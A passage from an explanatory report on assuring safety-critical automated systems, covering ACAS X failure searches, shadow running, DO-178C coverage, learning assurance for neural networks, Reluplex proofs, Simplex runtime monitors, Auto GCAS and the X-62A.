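In one typical failure, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay before the pilot responded, so the climb took the pilot towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but too late. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. It then told all three to fly at the same vertical rate, and they converged. The developers already knew about this problem, and both they and the TCAS developers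 were working on it. The method found a real design weakness without access to the design.

Other failures happened only when pilots did something they rarely do, such as manoeuvring hard against an instruction before obeying it. Some were even less likely than the simulator implied, because it left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. People therefore had to judge which results mattered. The simulated sensors also had no noise, so the search could not find any failure that depended on a bad radar reading.

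To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran a copy of the simulator for each system, using the same random seeds, and rewarded the search for finding near-collisions that happened with one system but not the other. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. ACAS X waited longer before alerting, which spared pilots unnecessary alerts but sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions so late that the aircraft crossed in altitude three times.

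The 28 cases came from only 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, so many were variations on the same encounter, and the counts are a poor measure of relative safety. Separate studies by MIT Lincoln Laboratory provide a better measure because they sampled large numbers of encounters without searching for failures.

| Simulated encounters | Near-collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | With ACAS X | Reduction |
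|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 75 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 100,000, much riskier | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts. The random simulations showed that it was safer overall, and its developers used the search to find its remaining weaknesses.

### Shadow running and staged release

A simulator contains only what its designers put into it. In shadow running, a new system receives live data and computes decisions alongside the old one, but nobody acts on the new system's decisions. In European air traffic trials, the new system processes all live traffic information, including radar data and flight plans, without directly affecting traffic, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database.

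The Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL tested its new system, iCAS, at Schiphol airport by having controllers work with real flight plans and surveillance images as if the system were already in use (LVNL, *Daytime operations at Schiphol tested with iCAS*). LVNL then ran simulated scenarios. Its present system, which has run for almost 30 years, continues to handle the traffic until iCAS is fully operational, which LVNL expects in 2027–2028 (LVNL, *Project iCas*).

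Shadow running also tests whether people can work with a system. Controllers at Bangalore, Hyderabad and Mumbai airports in India complained during shadow operations that the new displays caused discomfort and that aircraft labels were hard to read, according to Hindustan Times' *Air traffic controllers raise concerns over new automation system displays*. Tests of the software's calculations would not have found these problems, which the controllers' guild urged the authority to correct before commissioning the system.

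When the old and new systems disagree, engineers know which cases to examine, but they get no such signal when both make the same mistake. They also cannot see what would have happened if the new system had been in charge. If it would have turned an aircraft left and the controller turned it right, the new system makes its next decision in a situation it would not have created. A trading algorithm that runs on live prices without placing orders has the same problem, since its orders might have moved those prices.

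Staged release lets a system affect the real world in a limited area first. In September 2026 the FAA introduced SMART, an AI tool that predicts congestion and suggests changes to flight paths, but only in the airspace around Washington. Staff are supposed to review its suggestions before acting on them. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays, not improve safety. Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* reports that the FAA plans to start its new air traffic management software in high-level airspace between airports and expand from there.

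London took a similar approach with its traffic signals. Browne (2020), in *'SCOOT over'*, reported that FUSION, a new system for adjusting signals to traffic, would start at a few "living laboratory" sites. By June 2024, the city's transport authority, TfL, had prepared a platform on which FUSION could replace the 30-year-old SCOOT system.

Organisations often begin where the work is simplest or a failure would do least harm, which is sensible but limits what they learn. A system's good record with aircraft cruising at high altitude is weak evidence of how it will handle aircraft queuing to land.

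### When the system is a trained model

Some of these methods suit trained models well. Lee and colleagues' search needed only a definition of a near-collision, not access to the system's workings or a specification of its correct advice. Testers can also use a simulator to check a model that recognises pedestrians, because the simulator's data include each pedestrian's position.

Methods based on a list of requirements or inputs transfer less well to machine learning. No requirement specifies which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian, and nobody knows where the boundary lies between images a network recognises and images it misses. Testers can still combine conditions such as rain, darkness and dark clothing, but NIST's finding that failures involve six or fewer conditions comes from programs that people wrote. A network combines thousands of pixels in each decision, so there is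 little reason to expect the same limit. Testers may also fail to list the condition that matters.

Searching in a simulator avoids the need for a complete list, but the results depend on how closely the simulator matches real driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. A simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, and one with unrealistic flaws produces false alarms that waste engineers' time. Different simulators can also give different results for the same driving system. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one aspect of the gap, such as sensor readings and the car's behavior.

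The gap also depends on the purpose of the test. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners at several companies said that a simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing how it perceives the road. Lighting, shadows and reflections are expensive to reproduce.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how far failures carry over between simulation and the real world. They built a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, made a digital copy of it, and ran both on matching indoor tracks. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network trained on about 180,000 camera images to steer directly from the camera's input. The other had separate parts for detecting obstacles, planning a path and controlling the car, and used a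 conventional algorithm for the detection. They also tried two intermediate set-ups, in which the real car drove using either entirely simulated sensor data or real data with virtual objects added.

| Test | Failures in simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Real car, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
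| Separate parts, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation gave wrong results in both directions. In simulation, the neural network failed at the bend, where the real car had no trouble, and passed in the unfamiliar room, where the real car left the track every time. The simulated track matched the real one in shape, floor and lane markings, but the researchers think its unchanging visuals hid the differences that confused the network. On an easier layout, both systems passed every test in every set-up, so agreement between simulated and real results on easy cases did not show that the simulator was reliable on hard ones.

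Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the failures of the system with separate parts to its perception. When they gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The simulated sensors had been too perfect. This system's obstacle detector was not a trained model, so the problem is not unique to machine learning, though models that depend on images are particularly exposed to it. The experiment involved few runs, a toy-sized car and indoor tracks, so it provides little evidence of how often commercial simulators mislead their users. It does show that a simulated failure rate can be 0% when the real one is 50% or more. Importance sampling would not correct this error, because its weights account for how often a situation arises, not for what the simulator gets wrong in that situation.

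A few real runs can reveal such errors. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to choose safe conditions for a learned driving controller, then compared the simulated results with measurements from a real vehicle in those conditions. The comparison revealed a defect in the simulator that neither set of data showed alone. Its errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because more sideways acceleration produces more roll in a real vehicle. But the real runs were at about 6 metres per second, in conditions where the simulator predicted that the manoeuvre would succeed. Testers cannot easily make the same comparison in conditions where it predicts a crash, and most of a search for failures takes place in those conditions.

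## Evidence from requirements, code and training data

Aviation authorities accept airline software that testing alone could not have shown to be safe enough, because they also examine how its developers specified, wrote and checked it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12C. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to satisfy their rules on software.

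### Levels, traces and reviews

Developers first work out the worst outcome a software failure could lead to. This sets the software's level and therefore how many objectives they must meet. An objective is something they must show, such as that every requirement is precise enough to test. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independent checking | Code that the tests must cover |
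|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No minimum |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No minimum |

The biggest step is between Levels D and C. At Level D, developers must show that the software meets its main requirements, but nobody has to review the source code.

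Tracing links requirements to code and tests. Suppose the software must warn the crew if the landing gear is not down and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are set for landing. The developers break this into detailed requirements, then link each one to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. The links reveal any requirement that the developers forgot to implement. They also reveal code that no requirement calls for. Nobody has considered what that code might do in flight, so the developers must either remove it or write the missing requirement. Some detailed requirements come from design choices, such as how often to read the altimeter, and safety engineers check that these create no new hazard.

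DO-178C does not attach a failure rate to any level. Level A software may control functions whose failure would be catastrophic, but nobody claims to have measured its failure rate at one in a billion hours. Confidence comes from several people reading the requirements and the code and agreeing that they match. In Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation, this sort of work would justify a high prior confidence that the software has no faults.

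### Coverage of a three-input decision

Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. Extra tests written from the code just to raise coverage would only confirm that the code does what it does, not that it meets the requirements.

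The strictest measure in DO-178C is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies at Level A. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the landing gear warning, which has three conditions.

| Test | Gear not down | Below 500 feet | Flaps set for landing | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
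| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in the gear, and the outcome changes, so the gear affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for altitude, and tests 2 and 3 for the flaps. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

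Weaker coverage measures miss more errors. Statement coverage needs only test 1, which runs the line of code that sounds the warning. Decision coverage needs one test in which the warning sounds and one in which it doesn't, such as tests 1 and 4. Code that ignored the flaps would pass tests 1 and 4 but fail test 2.

MC/DC can also miss errors. If the programmer wrote "exactly one of" where the requirement has "either", the program would pass all four tests with full coverage. But it would give no warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its flaps set for landing and its gear up, which is when the crew most needs one. A sensible tester would try that case anyway because the requirement plainly includes it. Coverage could not reveal that 500 feet was the wrong height, because that mistake would be in the requirement itself.

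### Parts that nobody on the project can read

Certifiers already accept black boxes under this regime. The processor that runs the software may contain billions of transistors, and its manufacturer keeps the design secret, so certifiers rely on indirect evidence. The avionics company has to use the chip within the manufacturer's published limits, track its known defects, and run tests on the actual chip. Other customers use the same chip in very large numbers, so someone would probably have found any serious defect in its ordinary functions.

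Multicore processors take extra work to verify because programs on different cores compete for the same memory. A program that finishes in two milliseconds on its own might take five when another core is busy. In its guidance, the FAA expects developers to identify how the cores can interfere with each other and to show that each program still finishes on time.

Purchased software must meet the same objectives as other software. Suppliers of operating systems for aircraft sell the development records along with the code, so the buyer can show the authority that the objectives were met. If the records are missing, the buyer can reconstruct requirements and tests from the code, which is slow and expensive. The buyer can also isolate the purchased program so that its failure cannot disturb more critical functions on the same computer.

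DO-178C also lets applicants propose a product's service history as evidence. They have to show that the version is the same or that the changes don't matter, that the earlier use resembles the new one, and that operators reported problems reliably. If 200 aircraft each flew a navigation program for 3,000 hours a year for two years without a failure, the total of 1.2 million hours would support a failure rate of at most about 2.5 per million hours at 95% confidence. That is within the limit for a major failure condition, one per 100,000 hours, but far above the limit for a hazardous condition, one per ten million hours.

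It is difficult to judge whether a new use resembles the old one closely enough. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance system used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so a number in the program grew too large for the memory set aside for it. The Ariane 4 flights could not have revealed the problem, because none had produced a number that large.

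### Where the chain breaks for a trained network

Suppose developers train a network to find the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft's nose. They can write a requirement for it, such as detecting any runway within three kilometres, and trace that requirement to the network as a whole. But they can't trace it to the network's parameters, usually called weights, because people cannot interpret them, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. All three work for aerospace companies that would like to certify such systems: Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

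Tracing backward from code to requirements also fails, and this may be the greater loss. In conventional software, reviewers find unwanted functions by looking for code that no requirement explains. A network meant to recognise runways might have learned to recognise the approach lights instead, and would then fail at airfields without them. Reviewers would not find this fault by reading the weights.

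Code coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. The code that runs a network is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a loop. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree. A network with random weights, which could not find a runway, would get the same score. The developers could therefore satisfy every DO-178C objective for this code and learn only that it does the arithmetic correctly.

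In 2021 a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, described these problems in SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why developers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. The committee then began writing a new standard.

### Learning assurance

The proposed replacement is learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reports that the idea took shape in two projects EASA ran with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing cameras and software that spot other aircraft. The fullest account is EASA's non-binding guidance for applicants, a 283-page concept paper from March 2024 that sets out what the agency expects to ask of them.

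EASA defines learning assurance as the planned work that gives good reason to be confident that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements, perform well on data not used to train it (generalisation), and cope with small disturbances and unusual conditions (robustness).

Developers first declare an operational design domain, the conditions under which the model is meant to work. For the runway network, this might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, paved runways, and distances from three kilometres down to touchdown. The domain also determines what data they collect, which is why *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats it as a key part of the developer's argument.

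Developers then set requirements for the data, covering accuracy, correct labels and completeness. If they divide the operating domain into four positions of the sun, three bands of visibility, five distances and ten types of runway surface, they get 600 combinations, which at 200 images each require 120,000 images. A combination with no images is a gap in the data. But if they did not think to list wet runways that reflect a low sun, the data will look complete without any images of them.

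Next they split the data into separate sets for training the model, choosing between versions of it, and running the final test. They also record how they produced each version, from the raw images to the finished model. If the network misses a runway, investigators can use these records to check which images it learned from, but they can't trace the error to a faulty weight.

After training, developers usually convert the model, for instance by rounding its weights, so that it can run on a smaller computer in the aircraft. They have to show that the converted model behaves like the one they tested. The model then stays fixed, since EASA's concept paper covers only models that learn before they enter service.

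The concept paper also calls for numerical bounds on generalisation. The simplest bound comes from the final test. Suppose the developers test the network on n independent images from its operating conditions, none of which they used earlier, and it gets a share e of them wrong. With confidence 1 − δ, its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n).

If the network gets 1% of 10,000 images wrong, the bound at 95% confidence is about 2.2%. If it gets all 10,000 right, the formula for failure-free testing gives a tighter bound of about 0.03%.

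Developers would like a bound from the training data as well, since they have far more of it. But the training procedure picked this model because it fitted those data, so the bound has to allow for all the other models it could have picked. If there are N of them, the bound becomes

e + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n).

A network with a million weights of 8 bits each has 2 to the power of eight million possible versions, so ln N is about 5.5 million. With a million training images, the formula gives an upper bound of about 166% on the error rate, which is useless. Theorists have found sharper bounds, but the final test is still more convincing evidence, subject to its conditions about independence and realistic inputs. EASA has also sponsored a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods for checking generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

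The FAA has started from individual applications. The first case it agreed on is a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilots, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. A compact neural network replaces a much slower algorithm. Because the pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion, the function is only Level D. Collins described the network's operating conditions, data, training and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its rules. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, which makes this network much easier to check than one that interprets images.

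### Proofs about networks

Testing covers only the inputs tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. In aviation, developers are already allowed to replace some tests of conventional software with proofs. The best-known attempt to use proofs on a neural network involves ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft.

The designers of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, computed a large table that scores five possible instructions for each situation: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving statements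 about such networks.

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which neurons pass on zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can quickly check whether any input in the range breaks a rule. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ such choices, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when the proof requires it.

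A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x − y, or zero if that is negative. The other does the same for y − x, and the output is their sum. The rule to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a rough estimate allows an output of 2, which is too high to prove the rule. The proof splits the first neuron into two cases. If x is at least y, the second neuron gives zero and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If x is less than y, the first neuron gives zero and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every possible input, so the rule always holds.

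Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. They also found a network that broke a rule. When the two aircraft were far apart in altitude and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have kept that advice or cleared the alert, but for some inputs it did neither. Some proofs took more than a day, and several others did not finish within the time limit.

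Newer tools answer most of the same ACAS Xu questions within two minutes each. In the annual competition for such tools, researchers have also proved statements about much bigger networks, including an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but these statements are far narrower. A typical proof shows that tiny changes to the pixels of one photograph cannot change the network's answer. It does not cover other photographs, and nobody can specify in terms of pixels what all runways look like. What the tools can verify therefore depends as much on the question as on the size of the network.

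Even a complete proof covers only what the network does with the numbers it receives. If a faulty sensor reports that the other aircraft is five kilometres away when it is one kilometre away, the network will give advice suited to five kilometres, and the proof will still be correct. MCAS had the same weakness, since a correct program acted on readings from one faulty sensor. Engineers can add a check for inputs unlike the training data, but a wrong distance may resemble that data and pass the check.

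Proofs can also miss errors caused by rounding, because most assume exact arithmetic and the aircraft's computer rounds. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find inputs that caused errors in networks that had passed a verification tool's checks. Each ACAS Xu proof also covers only a single advisory, but keeping two aircraft apart requires a series of advisories and pilots or autopilots that follow them.

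### The rules so far

EASA's rules for AI in aviation are still unfinished. In November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

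A second proposal will adapt this general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) scheduled it for the first quarter of 2026, with final decisions in 2027. In September 2026 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described it as forthcoming. The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet answered the comments. EASA (2026) has also drafted a third edition of its concept paper, which extends to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and to systems that operate with no person present.

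The joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments on an early ballot and gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, in functions up to Level C.

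The FAA has reservations about the standard's emphasis on the development process, because a developer can follow a good process and still end up with a poor model. It would rather see evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and what it does outside its operating conditions. But this evidence comes mostly from tests, which have the limits of all tests.

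### How much confidence the evidence deserves

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this kind of evidence amounts to assurance in the strong sense. They contrast their own approach with "trustworthy AI", which tries to assure the trained model itself. Their criticism of other work on more reliable AI also applies here, because better data may improve a network without showing how often it will fail. Confirming that all 120,000 runway images have correct labels does not show what the network learned from them.

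Like learning assurance, DO-178C provides indirect evidence, since neither gives a failure rate. But people can read conventional code and see what it will do, and decades of flying have shown that software developed to this kind of standard rarely fails to meet its specification. Learning assurance has no comparable record yet.

Regulators make a more modest case than Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism might suggest. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) argues that evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system, and that some uses of AI bring safety benefits that conventional methods cannot. It also insists that AI must not lower safety expectations. For now, EASA accepts no trained models at Levels A and B. Starting with less critical functions lets authorities build up a record before they decide about more critical ones.

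The number of test hours required supports this boundary. A minor failure condition has a limit of about one occurrence per thousand hours, which 3,000 failure-free hours can demonstrate at 95% confidence. A major one needs 300,000 hours, which a hundred units can complete in about four months. A hazardous one needs 30 million hours, which would take the same hundred units 34 years. So up to Level C, developers can in principle back up learning assurance with direct tests of the finished model, provided that the tests reflect real use. Above Level C, they would have to rely on the process evidence alone, which is weakest at those levels.

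According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have shown that some trained models, including one that classifies runway signs, can meet conventional requirements up to Level C, but the standard methods are insufficient at higher levels.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has pressed for stricter conditions. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, and says that labelling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. A strict reading of this position would rule out most neural networks, including ones whose failures are harmless.

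Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA also does not allow a lower assurance level just because the network is one part of a larger system. Developers who want a network to help with a Level A function therefore need a stronger argument. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer one based on a simpler component that can overrule the network when it goes wrong.

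## Runtime monitors that hand control to a simple fallback

The cabinet beside a road junction contains a complicated signal controller and a simple device that can overrule it. The controller decides which lights to turn on. It may follow a schedule of timing plans, take orders from a control centre, or let a computer choose the timing from detector data, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from Kansas City's regional planning body. The simple device, called a conflict monitor, stores a list of the traffic movements that may have a green light together and measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. If it detects green lights for two movements that aren't allowed together, it disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets all the junction's signals flashing.

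The list is short enough to check completely, because a monitor with 16 channels, one for each group of lamps, has 120 pairs to allow or forbid. The monitor responds the same way whether a software fault or a short circuit in the wiring turned on both greens. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, part of the Texas signals manual, calls for flashing red in every direction after a malfunction, which drivers treat as a stop sign. The signals keep flashing until a technician repairs them, according to *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* (2021), from Jefferson County, Colorado.

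Researchers have trained neural networks in traffic simulators to choose signal timings by trial and error, usually with a reward for shorter queues or less delay. A city could connect such a network to its signals without knowing how it chooses. The network might still ask for two conflicting greens, but the monitor would end them within about half a second. (It waits that long so that brief flickers of voltage don't set it off.)

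The monitor does not prevent bad timing. A network rewarded for moving as many vehicles as possible may learn to leave one car waiting on a side street indefinitely. It could also send so much traffic down one road that the queue blocks the next junction, without ever showing conflicting greens. Engineers can add other simple limits, such as a maximum green time that would end the wait on the side street, but nobody has a simple rule that separates good timing from timing that causes congestion.

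The monitor also can't detect which signals drivers see. Jefferson County mentions that crashes and strong winds occasionally turn signal heads towards the wrong traffic. The monitor doesn't respond because the voltages are still correct.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the general form of this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its first purpose was to let engineers try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while those systems were running.

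Simplex has a main controller, a runtime monitor and a fallback. The main controller performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe. The monitor checks the system while it operates and decides whether the main controller may stay in charge. If not, the fallback takes over, which is a simpler controller or a safe state. Engineers use conventional methods to assure the monitor and the fallback, and the whole arrangement is known as runtime assurance. The fallback does not have to do the same job as the main controller, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. For example, a driverless car's fallback can stop somewhere safe instead of finishing the journey.

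Simplex is attractive because it splits one impossible claim into two more manageable ones. Suppose a learned controller steers an aircraft towards disaster once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail on one in a million of those occasions. The rate of catastrophe is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which is aviation's limit. Testers can support the first figure at 95% confidence with 3,000 hours in which the controller never heads for disaster. The second needs about three million simulated emergencies without a failure. If each takes ten seconds, a hundred computers can run them in three and a half days. The monitor and fallback are also simple enough for people to read and check line by line.

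Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such architectures can provide strong assurance for a whole system while assuming very little about its AI components. Engineers had already used similar methods to include purchased software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

The multiplication is valid only if the emergencies in the tests resemble those the controller causes in operation, and if no single event makes both the controller and its monitor fail. If one emergency in ten came from a broken sensor that gave both of them false readings, catastrophes would occur about once every 10,000 hours, however well the monitor worked the rest of the time.

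The standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for this arrangement, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to cover aircraft in general. In the standard, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround the untrusted part, called the complex function. Another component checks incoming data before the monitor uses them. Developers still have to decide what counts as unsafe and show that the trusted parts work.

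### When to hand over

A monitor that waits for a vehicle to break a rule acts too late, because vehicles take time to stop or turn. Engineers therefore define two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that breaks no rule, such as any position inside a boundary. The recoverable set contains only the safe states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. A drone one metre inside its boundary and flying outwards at full speed is in the safe set but not the recoverable set.

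At each check, the monitor leaves the main controller in charge only if the system will still be in the recoverable set at the next check, whatever the main controller does in between. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback. Because this rule allows for the worst possible command, engineers don't have to predict what the main controller will do. The rule therefore works equally well whether the commands come from a neural network or are random.

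Suppose a drone has a top speed of 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². Up to half a second may pass between a check and the moment the brakes take effect. The worst command is to fly straight at the boundary at top speed. With speed v, delay t and braking a, the drone needs a distance of

v × t + v² ÷ 2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ 10 = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The monitor must therefore take over at least 50 metres before the boundary. The answer is sensitive to the assumptions.

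| Assumption | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Handover distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 20 m | 40 m | 60 m |
| Tailwind cuts braking to 4 m/s² | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m |
| 20 m/s is not the top speed, and the drone can still accelerate at 5 m/s² | 10.6 m | 50.6 m | 61 m |

If engineers overlooked the tailwind and set the monitor to 50 metres, the drone would cross the boundary at about 9 metres per second even though the monitor worked as specified.

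Few systems have such a convenient formula. If linear equations describe the system and its limits, engineers can calculate the handover point and a suitable fallback in advance. For other systems there is no direct method, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. One alternative is reachability analysis, in which an onboard computer repeatedly calculates a region containing every state the system could reach over the next few seconds. The computer has to finish before the next decision, and it needs to know the current state. That is easy for a drone with a good position fix and much harder for a car that has to find pedestrians, usually with another trained model.

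### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, the programme manager Amy Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots who had passed out could not respond, and others often found the warnings premature and ignored them or switched them off.

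The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014, applies the Simplex switching rule with the pilot as the main controller. It combines GPS and motion sensors with a stored terrain map to build a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. The recovery consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). When the predicted path would hit the ground, the system takes control, carries out the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

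Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during training and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. The system rolled his F-16 upright and pulled it into a climb.

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, listed the design criteria for an automatic collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off.

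*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers measured what pilots would tolerate. Pilots flew at terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. They did not want to pull up with less than about 1.5 seconds left, so the engineers set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, which is too late for a person to react but enough time for a computer.

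Time works better than height as a trigger because a fixed height would be too late for an aircraft sinking fast or needlessly early for one sinking slowly. In 0.8 seconds, an aircraft sinking at 200 metres per second loses 160 metres, while one sinking at 20 metres per second loses 16. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted the system.

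By December 2026 Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin executive cited in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The F-35 has had it since 2019, and the US Navy is about to add it to two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. That is excellent backup for a trained pilot, but it would be weak protection against an untrusted controller. If a learned controller would otherwise hit the ground once in 1,000 hours, a guard that prevented 98% of those crashes would leave one in 50,000 hours, 20,000 times the rate aviation allows for catastrophic failures. Lyons and colleagues warn that human pilots who expect the system to save them may fly more aggressively, which could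 reduce its benefit.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force has let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 fighter. Its protection system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board, according to The Air Current.

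Learned controllers first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance they would cover in just over a second.

Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, the controller's record of failure-free flying would start again from zero after each change, so it could never have justified the next flight. But the team did not change the safety trips, so the evidence for them still applied to each new version. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that every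 flight counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

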